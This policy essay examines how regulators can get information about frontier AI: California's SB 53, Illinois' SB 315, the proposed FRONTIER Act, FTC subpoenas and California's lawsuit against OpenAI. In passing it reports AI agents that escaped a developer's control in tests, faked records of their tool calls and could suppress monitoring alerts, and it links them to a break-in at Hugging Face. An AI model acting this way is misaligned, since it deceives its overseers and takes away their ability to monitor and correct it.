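In a September letter, prominent organisations from both the left and the right asked for the framework's release. They argued that the government would probably lose the public's trust if it lacked accountability. Their request seems modest, since a version with the classified parts removed would give them most of what they want.

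Opinion on CAISI is more divided. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hopes to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such work. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI would benefit from both, since it has $10 million a year and no permanent director. But the White House could provide both without controlling CAISI's reports, so this is a better argument for the new reporting line than for the silence.

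### A comparison with nuclear inspectors

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreements, states accept nuclear inspections but can influence who carries them out. If a state refuses a particular inspector, the agency proposes someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's director can take the matter to its governing board.

AISI has no comparable agreement with the United States. The US government could ask developers to exclude the whole institute, did not have to accept a substitute, and no board could hear a complaint. The British government had to rely on persuasion, which worked within three weeks of Politico's report but might not work for a country with less influence, or for Britain under a different US president.

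Governments could adopt the useful part of the nuclear arrangement without creating an international inspectorate. The US and Britain could agree that AISI would get any model within, say, ten days of CAISI receiving it. If the US wanted longer, it would have to give AISI its reasons in confidence. The US may not want to commit to this, particularly for models that can break into computer systems.

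Without needing anyone's consent, AISI could regularly publish which models it had asked to test, when it received each one and how long it had before release. Readers would then not have to depend on leaks to learn that a government had blocked AISI's access to a model.

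## Laws, subpoenas and lawsuits in the United States

In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, courts, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can order a developer to hand over information, a power Britain's AISI lacks. The main tool of these US authorities is the subpoena, a legal order to produce records or give testimony. A developer can refuse a private evaluator without giving a reason, but if it resists a subpoena, a judge can decide whether it must comply.

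Even when a developer is legally required to hand over records, it keeps some control over what the overseer sees, because its own staff and lawyers search its files and decide which records answer the request. They risk penalties if they hide something, but the overseer still has to know what to ask for. Several states now require developers to report some information before anyone asks.

### Reports under California's SB 53

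California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Large developers have to publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. With each new model they must publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

Developers covered by California's *SB 53* must tell the state about risks from models they use internally, normally every three months (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). But the law requires only a summary of any risk assessment, written by the developer, and the company keeps the model, its training data and its logs.

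Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to the text of the law on the legal database Counsel Stack, each report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the developer was using the model internally. State officials can share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The public cannot get the reports through a records request because they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

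### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly, as Goyal and colleagues point out. Illinois closely followed California's definitions in its own law, SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would broaden two of them:

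| Type of incident | When SB 53 and SB 315 cover it | When the FRONTIER Act would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | If it causes death or injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | If the harm results from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | On the same terms |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death or injury | Always |
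| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it | On the same terms |

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. Whether the agents' deception had to be reported is hardest to judge. Some agents faked the record of their tool calls during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception, so California could argue that the exception for tests doesn't apply. It would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes this judgement first, and the state may never hear about an incident that the developer decides not to report.

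A reporting duty would probably have changed little in this case. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Mandatory reports matter more when there is no outside victim to discover the incident.

### Illinois' yearly audit

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

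No other state requires such audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts.

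Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. An auditor could still write a lenient report in the hope of getting next year's contract, as under Gujarat's old rules, and Illinois does not require random assignment of auditors or repeat checks of their work.

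The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The Act does not mention interviews or model tests. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to compare one year's records with the next.

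The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and its own framework. The auditor does not have to determine whether the framework is good enough, so a company with vague commitments could pass more easily than one with precise ones.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports anyway, since they exempted such copies from the state's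 freedom of information law.

The Act also prohibits developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop safety staff from warning the state about serious dangers or violations. These warnings reach officials without passing through the company's lawyers, so they may be more useful than an audit when management is hiding something.

The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its ownership and contact details, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the audit and reporting duties. For these, a first violation costs at most $1 million and later ones $3 million each. For the smallest company the audits cover, a first fine would be at most

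$1 million / $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue

A large developer might prefer to pay that than publish a damaging report.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by then either (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

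The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require yearly compliance audits much like those in Illinois. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization". The organization would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally.

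The bill addresses several weaknesses of the Illinois audit:

- The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and would have to revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence from the AI industry.
- Verifiers would have access to staff and systems as well as records, and their reports would have to describe any material limits on that access.
- They would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
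- The department and the US attorney general could see the unredacted report and its supporting material.
- If an official thought a redaction in the public version went too far, the department would have to review it within 30 days.

The developer would still choose its verifier, but would have less control over what the government learned. The Commerce Department would gain control instead, because the bill exempts the reports sent to the department from federal freedom of information requests. The department's testing centre, CAISI, reportedly stopped publishing under pressure from the White House. State attorneys general could also opt to receive the verifiers' reports.

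The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify a final order in writing and publish it, with redactions if necessary. After the export order of June 2026, Anthropic complained that the government had not given the company the details of the government's security concern.

### Subpoenas from the FTC and the states

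The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

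Testimony can fill gaps in the documents. An investigator can ask an executive which people knew about a failed safeguard, what they discussed in a meeting without minutes, and why they went ahead. The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which is better suited to checking whether a company's safety promises match its records than to judging whether its models are safe.

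States moved sooner. On 3 August, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later, and California served its own on 30 September. An attorney general can write the questions without the company's agreement, whereas METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI had been limited to seven questions agreed in advance (Goyal et al.).

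### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 47 days after serving its subpoena. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a striking claim from the state's filing: OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. If both figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most:

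27 / 80 ≈ 34%

No court has tested these figures, and the two counts may define an incident differently. If the counts are comparable, they are the clearest evidence so far that legal pressure can reveal information omitted from voluntary disclosures. Other parts of the complaint rely on what OpenAI had already published, including an October report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

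California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

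California also claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). To prove this, the state will probably want records of earlier escapes, staff warnings, and the decision to run the test with some safeguards switched off. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery can also cover logs and technical systems. The newspapers suing OpenAI used it to obtain ChatGPT logs and search OpenAI's training data.

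The money at stake may matter less than the records. California wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a judge found 80 violations, the penalties would come to at most

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be far higher if the judge counted each misled user separately. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices.

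### What the public may never see

Even if California obtains everything it asks for, much of it may stay out of public view. Companies often argue that internal records contain trade secrets. Courts seldom let them withhold relevant evidence altogether for this reason. More often, a judge issues a protective order limiting who may read the material and how they may use it. The most sensitive documents may go only to the other side's lawyers and approved experts.

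Most documents exchanged in discovery never enter the public court file. If a party relies on one in a motion or at trial, it usually becomes public unless a judge seals it. If the two sides settle before trial, most of the records may stay private.

Legal privilege can keep records even from the overseer. It protects confidential communications in which a company seeks legal advice, and a related rule protects much of what its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If OpenAI's lawyers commissioned a study of why its monitors missed the break-in, the company might be able to withhold the study, but not the monitoring logs behind it. A court can also reject a company's claim to protection, as one did when it ordered Capital One to hand over its consultant's report on a data breach.

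In a lawsuit, a company usually has to list the documents it withholds as privileged so that the other side can ask a judge to check them, but readers of a redacted evaluation report have no way to request such a check.

FTC investigations are less public than lawsuits. The agency generally has to keep the material it collects confidential, and it can close an investigation without publishing what it found. A lawsuit begins with a complaint that the public can read, though some passages may be redacted.

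### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who may ask | What it reaches | Speed | Who can filter | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, SB 53 or SB 315 | Nobody has to ask | A short description | 15 days in California, 72 hours in Illinois; 24 hours in emergencies | The developer, which decides what qualifies | Anonymised totals |
| Yearly audit, SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Documents and other materials | Yearly from 2028 | The developer, through access rules and redactions | A summary and a redacted report |
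| Verification, FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Records, staff and systems | At least every six months | The developer in the public version, subject to government review | A summary and a redacted report |
| Investigative subpoena | The FTC or a state attorney general | Documents, logs and testimony | Weeks or months, longer if the company objects | The company's lawyers; a judge in a dispute | Often nothing unless the agency acts |
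| Lawsuit | Either side | Documents, logs, testimony and sometimes supervised inspection of systems | Months or years | The company's lawyers, then the judge | The complaint, open court filings and trial evidence |

Neither state law explicitly gives an agency the right to test a model. A court could order an inspection, but probably only after months of argument, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Legal compulsion therefore works best for finding out what a company knew and did. Overseers who want to test a model before release still mostly need the developer's cooperation.

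### Objections from the industry

Developers object that audits and investigations cost money and take staff away from other work. Anthropic said the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. Illinois will also charge large developers for running its law. Lawmakers have partly answered the objection by exempting smaller companies from the audits. The AI-assisted analysis for the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000, which is less than 0.1% of $500 million, the revenue at which Illinois starts requiring audits. A full audit would cost more, but probably not enough to threaten a company of that size. The burden on a few senior engineers may be harder to reduce, because they are best able to answer an auditor's questions.

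Companies also worry that auditors could carry secrets to a competitor or that government files could be hacked. Both laws and the FRONTIER Act keep incident reports confidential, and Illinois lets developers control how auditors handle documents. Charnock and colleagues suggest physically separating evaluators from work unrelated to the assessment. The FRONTIER Act strikes a better balance than Illinois does, because a developer could impose security rules on verifiers only if the rules were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets. Auditors in Illinois have no such protection against a blanket ban on notes.

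The objection that state rules conflict is so far stronger in principle than in practice. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, and each new state could add its own forms, deadlines and audits. But California, New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three have in effect created a national framework. Where deadlines differ, a developer can follow the shorter one. For example, a report sent to Illinois and California within 72 hours would meet both Illinois' 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law if that law's incident reporting and audit requirements are at least roughly as strict as its own.

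The FRONTIER Act would go further and stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks. An earlier draft would have limited this ban to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the bill introduced in July sets no end date. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, considered the July version better but still in need of "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

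A single national rule would be simpler for developers, and this one would be stronger than the state laws in several respects. But if the Commerce Department enforced it weakly, states could no longer rely on their own reporting and audit laws. They could sue under the federal act, although a federal case over the same violations would pause theirs. They would also keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as the unfair competition law California is using against OpenAI.
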